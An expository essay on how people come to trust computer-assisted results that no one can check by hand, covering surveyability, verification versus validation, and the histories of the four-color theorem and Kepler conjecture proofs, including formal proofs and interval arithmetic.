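# Trusting computations no person can check: computer-assisted proofs, climate models and computed values

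## What it means that a computation cannot be surveyed

Mathematicians and scientists accept many results that no person has checked from beginning to end, because a computer carried out most of the steps. One example is a 2016 result about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers where the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that every whole number from 1 to 7,824 can be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Those numbers have $2^{7825}$ possible colorings, which is a number with more than 2,300 digits, so no machine could try them one by one. Their program ruled out colorings in huge batches and recorded the steps, which take up about 200 terabytes.

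Nobody has read the 200-terabyte proof, but mathematicians accept its result. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025), a paper on proofs of this kind, assumes that a mathematician can check a generous 1,000 inference steps an hour and estimates that a single reading would take centuries. That looks like an underestimate. A mathematician who read at that pace for a thousand years without sleep would cover fewer than nine billion steps, so they could finish the proof only if its steps averaged more than 20,000 characters each.

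That trust may rest on someone having repeated the computation with a different program, run a small checker over its record or, in the sciences, compared the output with what happened. These checks serve different purposes and fail in different ways. They also matter for a much stranger kind of computation, one that produces computed values. Computed values are a machine's answer to what given people would value after idealized reflection, which means reasoning with better information, more time and fewer errors. Such a computation would presumably be far too long for a person to read. If people trusted it at all, they would have to do so on the same sort of grounds as they trust the result about 7,825, and it is far from obvious that those grounds carry over.

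### Surveyable proofs and opaque processes

The word "surveyable" translates a term of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Wittgenstein required people to be able to reproduce a proof and recognize the result as the same proof, but did not require the proof to be short or easy.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko introduced the word "surveyable" into arguments about computers in 1979, three years after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove that four colors suffice for any map. He held that a proof in the traditional sense is convincing, surveyable and formalizable, which means that someone could rewrite it in a strict logical language. He accepted that the four-color proof was convincing and formalizable but denied that it was surveyable, and he concluded that computers had brought experiment into mathematics.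 Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, point out that he used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking a proof in at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it line by line.

A proof or computation is surveyable, in the sense that matters for trust, when it is short and clear enough for a competent person to check line by line from beginning to end. Secco and Pereira use O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between "local" surveyability, the ability to check each step, and "global" surveyability, a grasp of why steps of that kind are enough to prove the theorem. A proof can be globally surveyable without being locally surveyable. It is easy to see that ruling out every coloring of the numbers up to 7,825 would settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, but no person can check every step needed to rule them out.

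Paul Humphreys describes the same difficulty in computer simulation. A simulation calculates how a model changes over time, step by step, often because nobody can solve the model's equations on paper. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is common, and people can often overcome it by learning more, but they cannot overcome essential opacity. Humphreys thinks that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings.

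Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take the "relevant elements" in the definition to be the steps of a justification. They say a person can miss these steps because a computer generates and discards them too fast for anyone to catch, or because the full record would take too long to check. What counts as a step depends on the person. Someone who understands a processor's circuits can treat a whole circuit as one step, so a program that only prints a greeting is not opaque to that person. Durán and Formanek take "could not" to refer to the limits people really have, which are finite time, space and minds. If it meant logical impossibility, hardly any computation would be essentially opaque, because a reader who lives for a million years is logically possible.

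### Too long, out of sight, or scattered

The simplest obstacle to surveying a computation is its length, which is a matter of degree. Haken wrote that a person could do the computer's part of the four-color proof by hand, in about 3,000 hours for one large configuration (one of the cases in the proof). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes this passage and takes it to mean that a patient person could have verified the first computer proof. That is fair for a single case, which would take about a year and a half of full-time work. But the proof has more than a thousand cases, and even if the smaller ones went much faster, nobody has done the work by hand. Haken also said that work by hand would be less reliable, so it may be worse evidence than the computer run it is supposed to check.

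Programmers can also hide steps on purpose. They build large programs out of parts, and each part exposes to the others only what they need. Someone who calls a ready-made square-root routine sees only the input and the output. Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute call this information hiding, and nobody could write a large program without it. Julian Newman has argued that well-built software is not opaque, because its modular structure lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering itself produces opacity, because it leaves the programmer unable to relate the program to what the physical machine is doing.

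Both sides seem partly right. Modular structure helps a great deal once somebody suspects an error and looks for it. But it does not give anyone a view of the whole run, and testing cannot make up for this by trying every path. A small program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches in a row has about $10^{18}$ possible paths, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 36 years.

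The steps may also be spread among specialists, each of whom has checked a part. This can happen even with little use of computers, and the standard example is the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone. Simple groups are the ones that do not break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers do not factor. The theorem lists all the finite ones, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred authors wrote the proof, which fills well over 10,000 pages in several hundred journal articles, most of them published from the 1950s to the 1980s.

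Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. But the part on one class of groups, the quasithin groups, rested on a long manuscript by Geoffrey Mason that he never published and that turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. For some twenty years, mathematicians had been citing as a theorem a result whose proof had a gap that only a few specialists were in a position to see. Aschbacher and Smith found no missing group, which reflects well on the experts' judgment but less well on the procedure for accepting the proof.

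Humphreys mentions this kind of division of labor, in which no one person understands the whole, and says that opacity in computing has very different sources. A simple calculation supports him, since a determined expert reading five pages a day could finish the 10,000 pages in about five and a half years. So the classification is opaque to nearly everybody, but perhaps not essentially opaque to anyone. The gap lasted because people took one another's word for the parts they had not read.

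### The right sum of the wrong column

A computation can give the wrong answer to the question that prompted it even when somebody has followed every step. Suppose the treasurer of a club wants to know what the club spent last year. Her spreadsheet lists the prices that suppliers quoted in column C and the amounts that the club paid in another column. She mistakenly writes a program that adds up column C. The program returns 41,200, which is the correct total of the quotes but not the amount the club spent.

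The specification is the exact statement of what to compute or prove, here "add column C". Verification is checking that the computer carried out the specification correctly. The treasurer can verify her total by adding the column again on paper or by asking a friend to write a second program, and she will get 41,200 each time. Validation is checking that the result answers the intended question. When she compares the total with the bank statement, which shows 38,750, validation fails even though the column was added correctly.

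No amount of further verification would have revealed the mistake. The friend's program would not have revealed it either if she had told him to add column C. It might have if she had told him only what she wanted to know and let him find the column himself.

In mathematics, the specification is the statement of the theorem, so if that statement is slightly wrong, even a flawless proof establishes the wrong result. Climate models can be checked against observations, but it is hard to say what computed values could be checked against.

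### Proofs for machines to check

A formal proof writes out every inference in a logical language, so that a machine can check all of it down to the axioms. Ordinary proofs skip many of these steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* gives the example of a very easy theorem, that a group has only one neutral element (the element that leaves every other unchanged, as 0 does in addition). The usual proof takes a line or two, while the formal version takes about 30 lines and its formulas convey little to a reader. Most mathematicians still hold that a sound proof is one that somebody could formalize with enough patience.

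A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs; the best known are HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. A certificate is a record that a program produces along with its result so that a simpler program can confirm the result without repeating the search. For example, the claim that 8,051 is not prime has a very short certificate, 83 × 97. Checking it takes one multiplication, which is less work than finding the factors. Certificates can also be very long, like the 200 terabytes of data about the number 7,825.

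Two of Tymoczko's marks of a proof, surveyability and formalizability, are in tension. Formalizing a proof lets a machine check every step, but it also makes the proof longer and duller, and so harder for a person to survey.

### Assurance without explanation

A surveyable proof usually does two jobs in one reading. It assures the reader that a statement is true, and it explains why. The paper *mathematical understanding* has a good small example from the ancient mathematician Diophantus. The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, and in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². This holds in general. If x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², then multiplying out and rearranging gives

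xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check that line in a minute. It also shows how to find the squares, and swapping the plus and minus signs inside the brackets gives the second way of writing 65.

The 200-terabyte proof offers plenty of assurance that the result is true but almost no explanation of why. It is still hard to say why the coloring fails at 7,825, and *What is a proof?* (2019) says that a short, intuitive proof may not exist. According to the same paper, many mathematicians ask whether such results are still mathematics. They find these proofs lacking in intuition, beauty and explanatory power. That is a real loss, but it is no reason to think the result false.

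*Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) points out that proofs by long lists of cases have this defect whether a person or a computer works through the cases. The panel also notes that people who formalize a proof normally start from one they already understand. In that case, the machine adds assurance without taking away any understanding.

A proof can also explain without giving assurance, since it can rest on a good idea and still contain a mistake. *What is a proof?* says that many published proofs have flaws, mostly minor ones, that human readers missed. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2023) hold that to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it. On this account, a reader can grasp the plan but overlook a bad step, or check every step without seeing the plan.

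How much the loss of explanation matters depends on what the result is for. Enayat retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav about a machine called PYTHIAGORA that decides any properly stated mathematical problem. Rav held that proofs carry methods, constructions and connections to other problems, so the machine's owner would have every answer but miss most of what mathematicians get from proofs. That may be good enough for someone who only needs to know whether a coloring exists. It is more awkward for someone who receives computed values from a machine, because the answer concerns what they would come to care about, and they cannot follow the reflection that was supposed to lead there.

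## The four-color theorem: a computer check repeated, simplified and formalized

The four-color theorem is the statement that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries have different colors. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point do not count as neighbors. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852, and Appel and Haken proved it with the help of a computer in 1976. Other mathematicians have since repeated the computer check in several ways, so the theorem is a good case for studying how much trust repetition can add. All of the proofs follow the same plan, which determines what each repetition could test.

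### Kempe's plan and his mistake

It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every junction. If more than three meet at a junction, one can cover it with a small extra country, color the new map and then erase the extra country. If some map of this kind needs five colors, then one with the fewest countries is called a minimal counterexample, and four colors suffice for every smaller map. The plan is to show that no minimal counterexample exists.

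Let the map have F countries (counting the outside as one), N junctions and E borders. Euler's formula gives F + N = E + 2. Three borders meet at each junction and each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. Substituting this into Euler's formula gives 2E = 6F − 12. Each border is a side of two countries, so the total number of sides is 2E. The average country therefore has 6 − 12/F sides, which is less than six, so at least one country has five sides or fewer.

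Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, based a proof on this fact in 1879. If the small country has two or three neighbors, one can remove it, color the smaller map and put it back, because a color is still free. If it has four neighbors, they may be red, green, blue and yellow in that order. The red and blue countries that can be reached from the red neighbor without crossing any other color form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Red and blue can be swapped throughout this chain without causing a clash. If the chain does not reach the blue neighbor, the swap turns the red neighbor blue and frees red for the country in the middle. If it does reach the blue neighbor, it separates the green neighbor from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow on the green neighbor's chain frees green.

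For a country with five neighbors, Kempe made two swaps at once. Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that this does not always work, because the first swap can break up the chain that the second one depends on. He used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colors are always enough.

A proof that people can check is reliable only if someone checks it well. People could check Kempe's proof by hand, but no one noticed its mistake for eleven years. Robin Thomas recounts in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that Peter Guthrie Tait published a different faulty proof in 1880, and that Julius Petersen found the gap in it eleven years later.

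### One reducibility check: the Birkhoff diamond

Kempe's method failed for a single five-sided country, so later mathematicians looked at larger groups of countries. A configuration is a connected group of countries with given numbers of sides, and the countries around it form its ring. A configuration is reducible if an argument like Kempe's shows that no minimal counterexample can contain it. In the simplest case, one removes the configuration, colors the rest of the map, and shows that the coloring always extends inward, either directly or after some color swaps. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, because any minimal counterexample would have to contain one of them, which reducibility rules out.

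George Birkhoff showed in 1913 that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. The East and West pentagons border each other, and both border the North and South pentagons, which do not border each other. The six countries in the ring around the diamond are numbered clockwise, so that North borders 1, 2 and 3, East borders 3 and 4, South borders 4, 5 and 6, and West borders 6 and 1.

The ring has $3^6 + 3 = 732$ colorings in which neighbors differ, but many of them differ only in the names of the colors. The 12 colorings that use two colors all have the same pattern. Another 240 use three colors and 480 use four, and each of these patterns appears under 24 namings, so there are 1 + 10 + 20 = 31 patterns in total. According to the historian Robin Wilson, 16 of the 31 extend directly to the diamond. For example, if the ring is red, green, red, blue, red, green, then North and South can be yellow,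 East green and West blue.

The other 15 patterns need swaps. One of them colors the ring red, green, blue, green, blue, yellow. North touches red, green and blue, so it has to be yellow. East then touches blue, green and yellow, so it has to be red. South touches green, blue and yellow, so it has to be red too, but East and South are neighbors and can't share a color.

In this ring, countries 1, 3 and 5 are red or blue and countries 2, 4 and 6 are green or yellow. If no red-blue chain links country 1 to country 3 or 5, a swap along its chain changes country 1 and nothing else in the ring. The same goes for 3 and 5. If none of the three is cut off from the others in this way, then red-blue chains link them all, and those chains wall off country 2 from 4 and 6. A green-yellow swap can then change country 2 alone. After any of these swaps, the coloring extends to the diamond:

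| Change in the ring | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 becomes blue | red | yellow | red | green |
| 3 becomes red | blue | yellow | red | green |
| 5 becomes red | yellow | red | blue | green |
| 2 becomes yellow | green | yellow | red | blue |

Some patterns, such as red, green, blue, red, green, yellow, can need a second round of swaps, but Birkhoff's argument deals with all 15.

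A patient reader can check the whole diamond by hand. Larger configurations are another matter, since a ring of 14 countries has 199,291 patterns.

### Finding an unavoidable set by discharging

Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who worked on the problem from the 1930s, invented a method called discharging for proving that a set is unavoidable. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon gets 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Since 2E = 6F − 12, the charges of the whole map add up to 12. Fixed rules then move charge between countries without changing the total. Some country must therefore end up with a positive charge, and the rules limit what its surroundings can look like.

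Wilson illustrates this with a result that Paul Wernicke published in 1904. If no country has fewer than five sides, then the map contains two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. If it contained neither, every neighbor of a pentagon would have at least seven sides. Moving a fifth of a unit of charge from each pentagon to each of its five neighbors would then leave all pentagons and hexagons at zero. A heptagon could become positive only if at least six of its seven neighbors were pentagons, but then two of those pentagons would be adjacent. A country with k ≥ 8 sides would receive at most k/5 and end at 6 − 4k/5 or lower, which is negative. So no country would have a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

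Wernicke hoped his two pairs were reducible, but nobody managed to show that they were. Heesch expected that a set both unavoidable and reducible would need about 10,000 configurations.

### What Appel and Haken did

In 1971 a computer check nearly led to a false proof. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer center at Brookhaven laboratory, had shown that the theorem would follow if a particular configuration was reducible in the simplest way. Heesch recognized it as one he had already listed as reducible. Shimamoto asked for a second check anyway, and after 26 hours the computer found that it was not reducible in that way. Repeating the check had caught the error, but by then the rumor of a proof had spread around the world.

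Appel and Haken instead concentrated on the discharging rules, changing them until no configuration needed a ring of more than 14 countries. Wilson reports that the final version had 487 rules. To show that their set of configurations was unavoidable, they checked about 10,000 neighborhoods by hand with the help of Haken's daughter Dorothea. Programs they developed with the graduate student John Koch tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility, which took about 1,200 hours of computer time. If a configuration took too long (30 minutes on the faster machine), they tried to replace it. They estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take five years of full-time work, though Haken elsewhere gave a much lower figure of 3,000 hours.

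Accounts of the proof give different sizes for the set of configurations. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* reports that Appel and Haken first reduced it to 1,936 and then to 1,482. Another common figure, 1,834, seems to come from the version they printed in 1977, before they removed more unneeded configurations.

Before Appel and Haken announced the result, Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of detailed working. She found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors, and corrected all but 50 herself. Those 50 took five days to repair. Haken was impressed by how stable the proof was, and he and Appel argued that a few bad configurations could do no lasting harm because others could easily replace them.

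This is decent evidence that the theorem is true. It is weaker evidence that the written proof was correct, because a proof with a bad configuration is incomplete until somebody replaces that configuration. Even if Laurel Appel caught 95 percent of the mistakes, about 40 were left.

### The errors found later and the two reasons for doubt

Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, went through about 40 percent of the hand-checked part for a thesis in 1981 and found one significant error in the discharging. Rumors spread that the proof had failed. Appel and Haken replied in the *Mathematical Intelligencer* in 1986 that the rumors misrepresented Schmidt's finding, and they explained how to repair errors of this kind. In 1989 they published the proof as a book, *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable*, correcting Schmidt's error and several that others had found.

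The repairs were local, as Appel and Haken had predicted. But one serious error had been found in the 40 percent of the material that was checked, so there might be one or two more in the rest, and few people wanted to look for them. According to the 1986 article, which Thomas quotes, a reader would face 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche.

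In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) gave two reasons why people doubted Appel and Haken's proof. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, as Appel and Haken had said themselves. The part meant for human readers was also so complicated and tedious that, as far as Robertson and colleagues knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They thought the reliance on a computer might be "a necessary evil", and they found the unchecked human part more disturbing.

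### Robertson and colleagues' new proof

The team began in 1993 by trying to read the old proof and soon gave up. To test the configurations, they would first have had to type in descriptions of 1,478 graphs. They decided it would be easier to write their own proof using the same approach, which took a year. Their unavoidable set has 633 configurations, and they needed only 32 discharging rules.

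Most importantly, a computer could now check both halves of the proof. Checking reducibility took about three hours on a workstation of the time. For the hardest cases of unavoidability, they wrote out about 13,000 lines of argument in a form that a program could verify in about 20 minutes. A person can check any single line, but hardly all 13,000. They answered the complaint that the part checked by hand was tedious by having a machine check it too, and they published the programs and data for anyone to run.

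Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) said in their announcement of the proof, *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, that they had used two independent programs to check reducibility and had also compared some of the programs' intermediate numbers. Comparing these numbers is a much better test than comparing verdicts, because all 633 configurations are supposed to be reducible. A broken program that always output "reducible" would therefore give the same verdicts as a correct one.

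Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the paper's referees, then wrote his own programs for both checks in Pascal (the originals were in C) and ran them on two different processors. Robertson and colleagues report that he found no discrepancies. Christopher Carl Heckman, a student of Thomas, wrote another program for the unavoidability check.

Repeating the check with a separately written program can catch a mistake in the first program, a faulty compiler or a faulty chip. Rerunning the original code catches much less. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that it misses programmer error, the most common cause of "computer" error. Even separate programmers sometimes make the same mistake.

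But the students could not catch an error in the instructions, because they took from the paper what counts as a reducible configuration and what the programs had to show. If the paper had been wrong about either, their programs would have repeated the error.

Robertson and colleagues were careful about such links between the programs and the argument. The configurations appear in the paper as drawings, but the programs read them from a file, and the two might not match. They suggested treating the file as the official list and the drawings as illustrations. One step of the proof relied on people looking at the drawings, so they also had the program check that step using the file. However, they omitted the proof of another step, which they called a "folklore" theorem, leaving readers to take it on trust. They described the proof as straightforward but lengthy.

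### The same programs with simpler mathematics

The proof also used a second, more complicated kind of reducibility. If the simple method fails, one can sometimes replace the configuration with something smaller instead of just removing it. This limits which ring colorings can occur, leaving fewer cases to handle. But the replacement may produce a country that borders itself, and such a map has no coloring. Every replacement therefore needs a check for this, and these checks were a major source of complications for Appel and Haken.

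Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, proved the theorem without replacements. His configurations are all "D-reducible", which means they have the simplest kind of reducibility, the kind the Birkhoff diamond has. He needed 2,822 of them, some with rings of 16 countries, and 42 discharging rules. The proof takes more computing than the 1997 one but relies on less mathematics. An error in the theory of replacements could have invalidated the earlier proofs but not this one.

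Steinberger, though, used Robertson and colleagues' programs with a few small changes, such as a higher limit on how deeply one of them could search. He presented this as an advantage because nobody would have to check new code, but a bug in the old programs could have accepted a bad configuration in both proofs. Because he changed the mathematics but kept the code, his proof complements the students' programs, which used new code for the existing mathematics.

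### Gonthier's formal proof

By then Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, had finished a formal proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq. In 2000 he had set out to prove the correctness of only part of the 1997 code. He succeeded, but this left open whether he had proved the right statement about the code. The specification of a reducibility program defines "reducible", and a mistake in that definition would make the proof of the program worthless. So he formalized the whole theorem, finishing in 2005. A wrong definition could then no longer go unnoticed, because the four-color theorem had to follow from it.

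Gonthier reused the 633 configurations and the 32 rules, but his proof does not depend on the earlier programs. *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* describes the new programs he wrote in the small programming language that is part of Coq's logic. He proved that any configuration his program accepts is reducible, so each configuration then needed only a run of the program inside Coq. A single configuration with a ring of 14 could involve 20 million cases and take an hour. If one of the 633 had not been reducible, the proof would have failed at that point.

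The formal proof also had to include steps that the earlier authors had skipped as obvious or folklore. Gonthier found that "obvious" facts about the geometry of maps were much harder to formalize than the programs.

Readers still have to trust the processor, the operating system, the compiler and Coq itself, whose small kernel accepts or rejects each proof step. People also use all of these for many other jobs, where faults have a chance to show up. Readers also have to trust the definitions. The proof is about 60,000 lines long, but to understand what it proves, a reader needs only the statement, about 30 lines that define maps and coloring, and about 200 that define the real numbers.

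Gonthier defines regions as neighbors if their boundaries share a point that is not a corner, and a corner as a point where at least three regions meet. Without the exception for corners, the four squares of a two-by-two grid would all be neighbors of each other, and the grid together with the area outside it would need five colors. The theorem would then be false, and Coq would never have accepted a proof of it. A definition that was too narrow would be worse. If the definition of a map had accidentally covered only maps with four regions or fewer, the theorem would have been trivial and Coq would have accepted a proof, so only a person who read the definitions could have caught the error.

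### The 2026 proof

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster way to color maps. Earlier proofs guarantee only one place where a map can be simplified. An algorithm based on them has to find that place, simplify the map and start again, which takes a number of steps proportional to n² for n countries. The new proof shows that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map and that they lie far enough apart to be handled together, which reduces the number of steps to n log n. For a million countries, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

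The drawback is a much larger set, with 8,202 configurations by Quanta Magazine's count. All of them are D-reducible, and they include Steinberger's. The team checked them with new C++ programs, so Steinberger's configurations have now been tested by different software for the first time. (One of the six authors is Bojan Mohar, whose student Fijavž repeated the check of the 1997 proof.) The unavoidability check covers more than $2^{100}$ possible neighborhoods, so the programs have to sort them into groups and check each group as a whole. All the checks together take a couple of hours on a 256-core machine.

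This version has no formal proof. Inoue and colleagues say that one would require a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++, since the task is too large for a slower language. Gonthier avoided that problem by rewriting the algorithms inside Coq, but Coq needed three days for what Robertson and colleagues' programs had done in three hours on machines ten years older. Inoue and colleagues instead ask readers to check that the algorithms do what the paper claims and that the C++ code matches them. They also had Google's Gemini go over the proof and the code, but say this guarantees nothing.

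The team posted the proof in March 2026 and revised it in October. The Foundations of Computer Science conference has accepted it for presentation in November 2026. The four-color theorem hardly needs the extra support, but the stronger claim about many places to simplify is new and so far seems to rest on one team's programs.

### What an error would have to get past

These proofs all rely on ideas from Kempe, Birkhoff and Heesch, so they could share a mistake. For example, the proofs of 1997, 2009 and 2026 use Birkhoff's result that a minimal counterexample contains no loop of five or fewer countries with more than one country on each side of it. If his argument had a gap like the one in Kempe's, the theorem would still be unproved even if all the programs ran perfectly and their results matched, and writing more programs to test configurations would not help.

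Gonthier's proof also covers Birkhoff's argument. A soundness bug in Coq could invalidate it but would not affect the other proofs. So if the theorem is false, readers must have missed a gap in the mathematics for decades, and Coq must also have a fault that happens to hide the same gap, which is very hard to believe. Gonthier's proof adds more here than another program for testing configurations would, because it relies on Coq rather than on readers to check the mathematics.

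None of the repetitions protects against a misstatement of the theorem. The conventional proofs start from graphs, with a point for each country and a line for each shared border, and don't prove that these graphs represent maps correctly. Gonthier's formal proof also covers that step, but people still have to judge whether his definitions describe what Guthrie meant by a map. That is fairly easy here because the definitions are short and anyone can compare them with a map on paper.

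## The Kepler conjecture: from exhausted referees to formal proof

The proof of the Kepler conjecture relies on computers even more heavily than the proof of the four-color theorem does. In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which mathematicians call the face-centered cubic packing. Its density, the fraction of space the balls fill, is $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 0.74.

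A single cube is enough to work out this number. Balls of radius 1 are centered on the cube's corners and on the centers of its faces, and they touch along the diagonals of the faces. Each diagonal therefore has length 4, each side has length $2\sqrt{2}$, and the cube has volume $16\sqrt{2}$. The cube contains an eighth of each of the eight corner balls and half of each of the six face balls, which makes four whole balls with a total volume of $16\pi/3$. Dividing by the volume of the cube gives $\pi/(3\sqrt{2})$, which equals $\pi/\sqrt{18}$.

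It is much harder to prove that no other packing is denser. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that this was true of packings whose centers form a regular grid, but that leaves out all the irregular ones. Hales (2022), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, explains why considering one ball at a time doesn't work. Suppose each ball gets the part of space that is closer to its center than to any other center. In Kepler's pyramid, these regions are solids with twelve diamond-shaped faces. But a ball's neighbors can also be arranged so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller. A packing can therefore be denser than Kepler's in places, and a proof has to show that lower density elsewhere always offsets this.

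### Twelve referees and a verdict of 99 percent

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, invited Hales to submit it and gave it to twelve referees. They received 250 pages of mathematics and more than three gigabytes of code and data, according to Rachel Thomas's *Welcome to the maths lab* (2004). Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told her that the editors had hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely, but had failed.

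The referees gave up after four years. Science (2005) reported that they were "99 percent" certain the proof was correct but could not vouch for the computer calculations, and that the editor had decided to include a disclaimer saying so. The *Annals* published a paper on the proof in 2005. The full proof appeared in *Discrete and Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

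The 99 percent figure described how convinced the referees felt, and they had good reasons to be. Much of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes the editors of the 2006 issue, who wrote that the reviewers had checked specific assertions in detail and found every one essentially correct.

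Spot checks like these are good evidence that errors are rare, but much weaker evidence that there are none. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong and the referees check 200 steps at random, they will miss the error 80 percent of the time. Despite the referees' checks, the published proof had a gap. It assumed, without a complete argument, that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons. Hales's team noticed this while rewriting the proof in more detail, and a section of the 2009 paper supplies the missing argument.

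### What the *Annals* asks of a computer proof

The experience led the *Annals* to adopt a policy on computer-assisted proofs, which is still posted on the journal's Editorial Board page. The journal will consider such proofs for exceptionally important theorems. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine what the authors did to prevent errors. The policy suggests interval arithmetic to guard against rounding errors, clear code and consistency checks against programming errors, and repeated calculations against computer errors. Authors must also provide their code and its output, which the journal keeps online.

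The policy requires "surveyable" code, but in a weaker sense than philosophers give the word. An interested person need only be able to check readily that the code essentially does what the authors claim. Someone may be able to read a program in ten minutes even if it runs for a year and nobody could follow the computation.

The programs for the Kepler conjecture were hard to survey even in this weaker sense. Hales, Harrison and colleagues point out that Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in several programming languages and Ferguson 137,000 lines of C. The program for the 1997 proof of the four-color theorem had fewer than 3,000 lines. But Hales and Ferguson had programmed the main algorithms separately and compared their results, the kind of consistency check the policy recommends.

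Later policies put more weight on access. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) say that independent researchers should be able to examine all relevant calculations. The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires authors to comment their code properly and make it available. These rules allow others to check a proof, but they don't ensure that anyone will.

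### A text and three programs

The proof consists of a text of about 300 pages and three computer programs. The text first divides space into cells in a way that depends on the packing. This reduces a problem about infinitely many balls to a problem about one ball and its close neighbors.

In the version that Hales's team later formalized, the reduced problem concerns a ball of radius 1 and all the neighbors whose centers are between 2 and 2.52 away from its own. Each neighbor gets a score that falls linearly from 1 at distance 2, where the balls touch, to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12. Kepler's pyramid reaches exactly 12, because each ball touches twelve others and the next nearest centers are about 2.83 away.

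At most 15 neighbors matter for this claim, but each can move by arbitrarily small amounts, so there are infinitely many arrangements to rule out. The proof sorts them into finitely many types. It represents each neighbor by a dot and joins certain pairs of dots with lines that don't cross, forming a network called a planar graph. The written part of the proof shows that the graph of any counterexample must meet a long list of conditions. Hales calls graphs that meet them "tame", and one of the programs lists them all.

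Another program is meant to show that no counterexample can have any of these graphs. The distances and angles in a counterexample would have to satisfy many inequalities at once, and the program searches for a contradiction among them. Many of the inequalities are nonlinear and hard to handle, so the program replaces them with linear ones. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose that $x + x^2 \le 3$ and $x \ge 2$. Writing $y$ for $x^2$ gives $x + y \le 3$, $x \ge 2$ and $y \ge 4$. These cannot all hold, because the last two imply that $x + y$ is at least 6.

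The replacement drops the requirement that y be the square of x. This can add solutions but never remove any, so if the linear inequalities have no solution, the original ones have none either. If the linear inequalities do have a solution, it may not satisfy the original ones. They had a solution for about half of the graphs, and the program then had to split the problem into cases with tighter inequalities.

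The remaining program proves about a thousand nonlinear inequalities that the rest of the proof relies on. Most describe small clusters of balls and have up to six variables, because the tetrahedron formed by four balls has six edges.

### Proving an inequality with intervals

A computer cannot prove an inequality by testing points, because there are always more points in between. Interval arithmetic avoids this problem by calculating with ranges of numbers. For example, it can represent π by the interval from 3.14 to 3.15. After every operation, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value always stays inside the interval.

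Suppose we want to prove that $x - x^2$ stays below 0.3 for all x from 0 to 1. (Its highest value is really 0.25, at x = 0.5.) If x lies between a and b, then x is at most b and $x^2$ is at least $a^2$, so $x - x^2$ is at most $b - a^2$. For the whole range from 0 to 1, this gives a bound of 1, which is true but useless. The bound gets better if we cut the range into equal pieces and calculate it for each piece:

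| Number of pieces | Largest bound on any piece | Below 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | no |
| 8 | 0.375 | no |
| 16 | 0.3125 | no |
| 32 | 0.28125 | yes |

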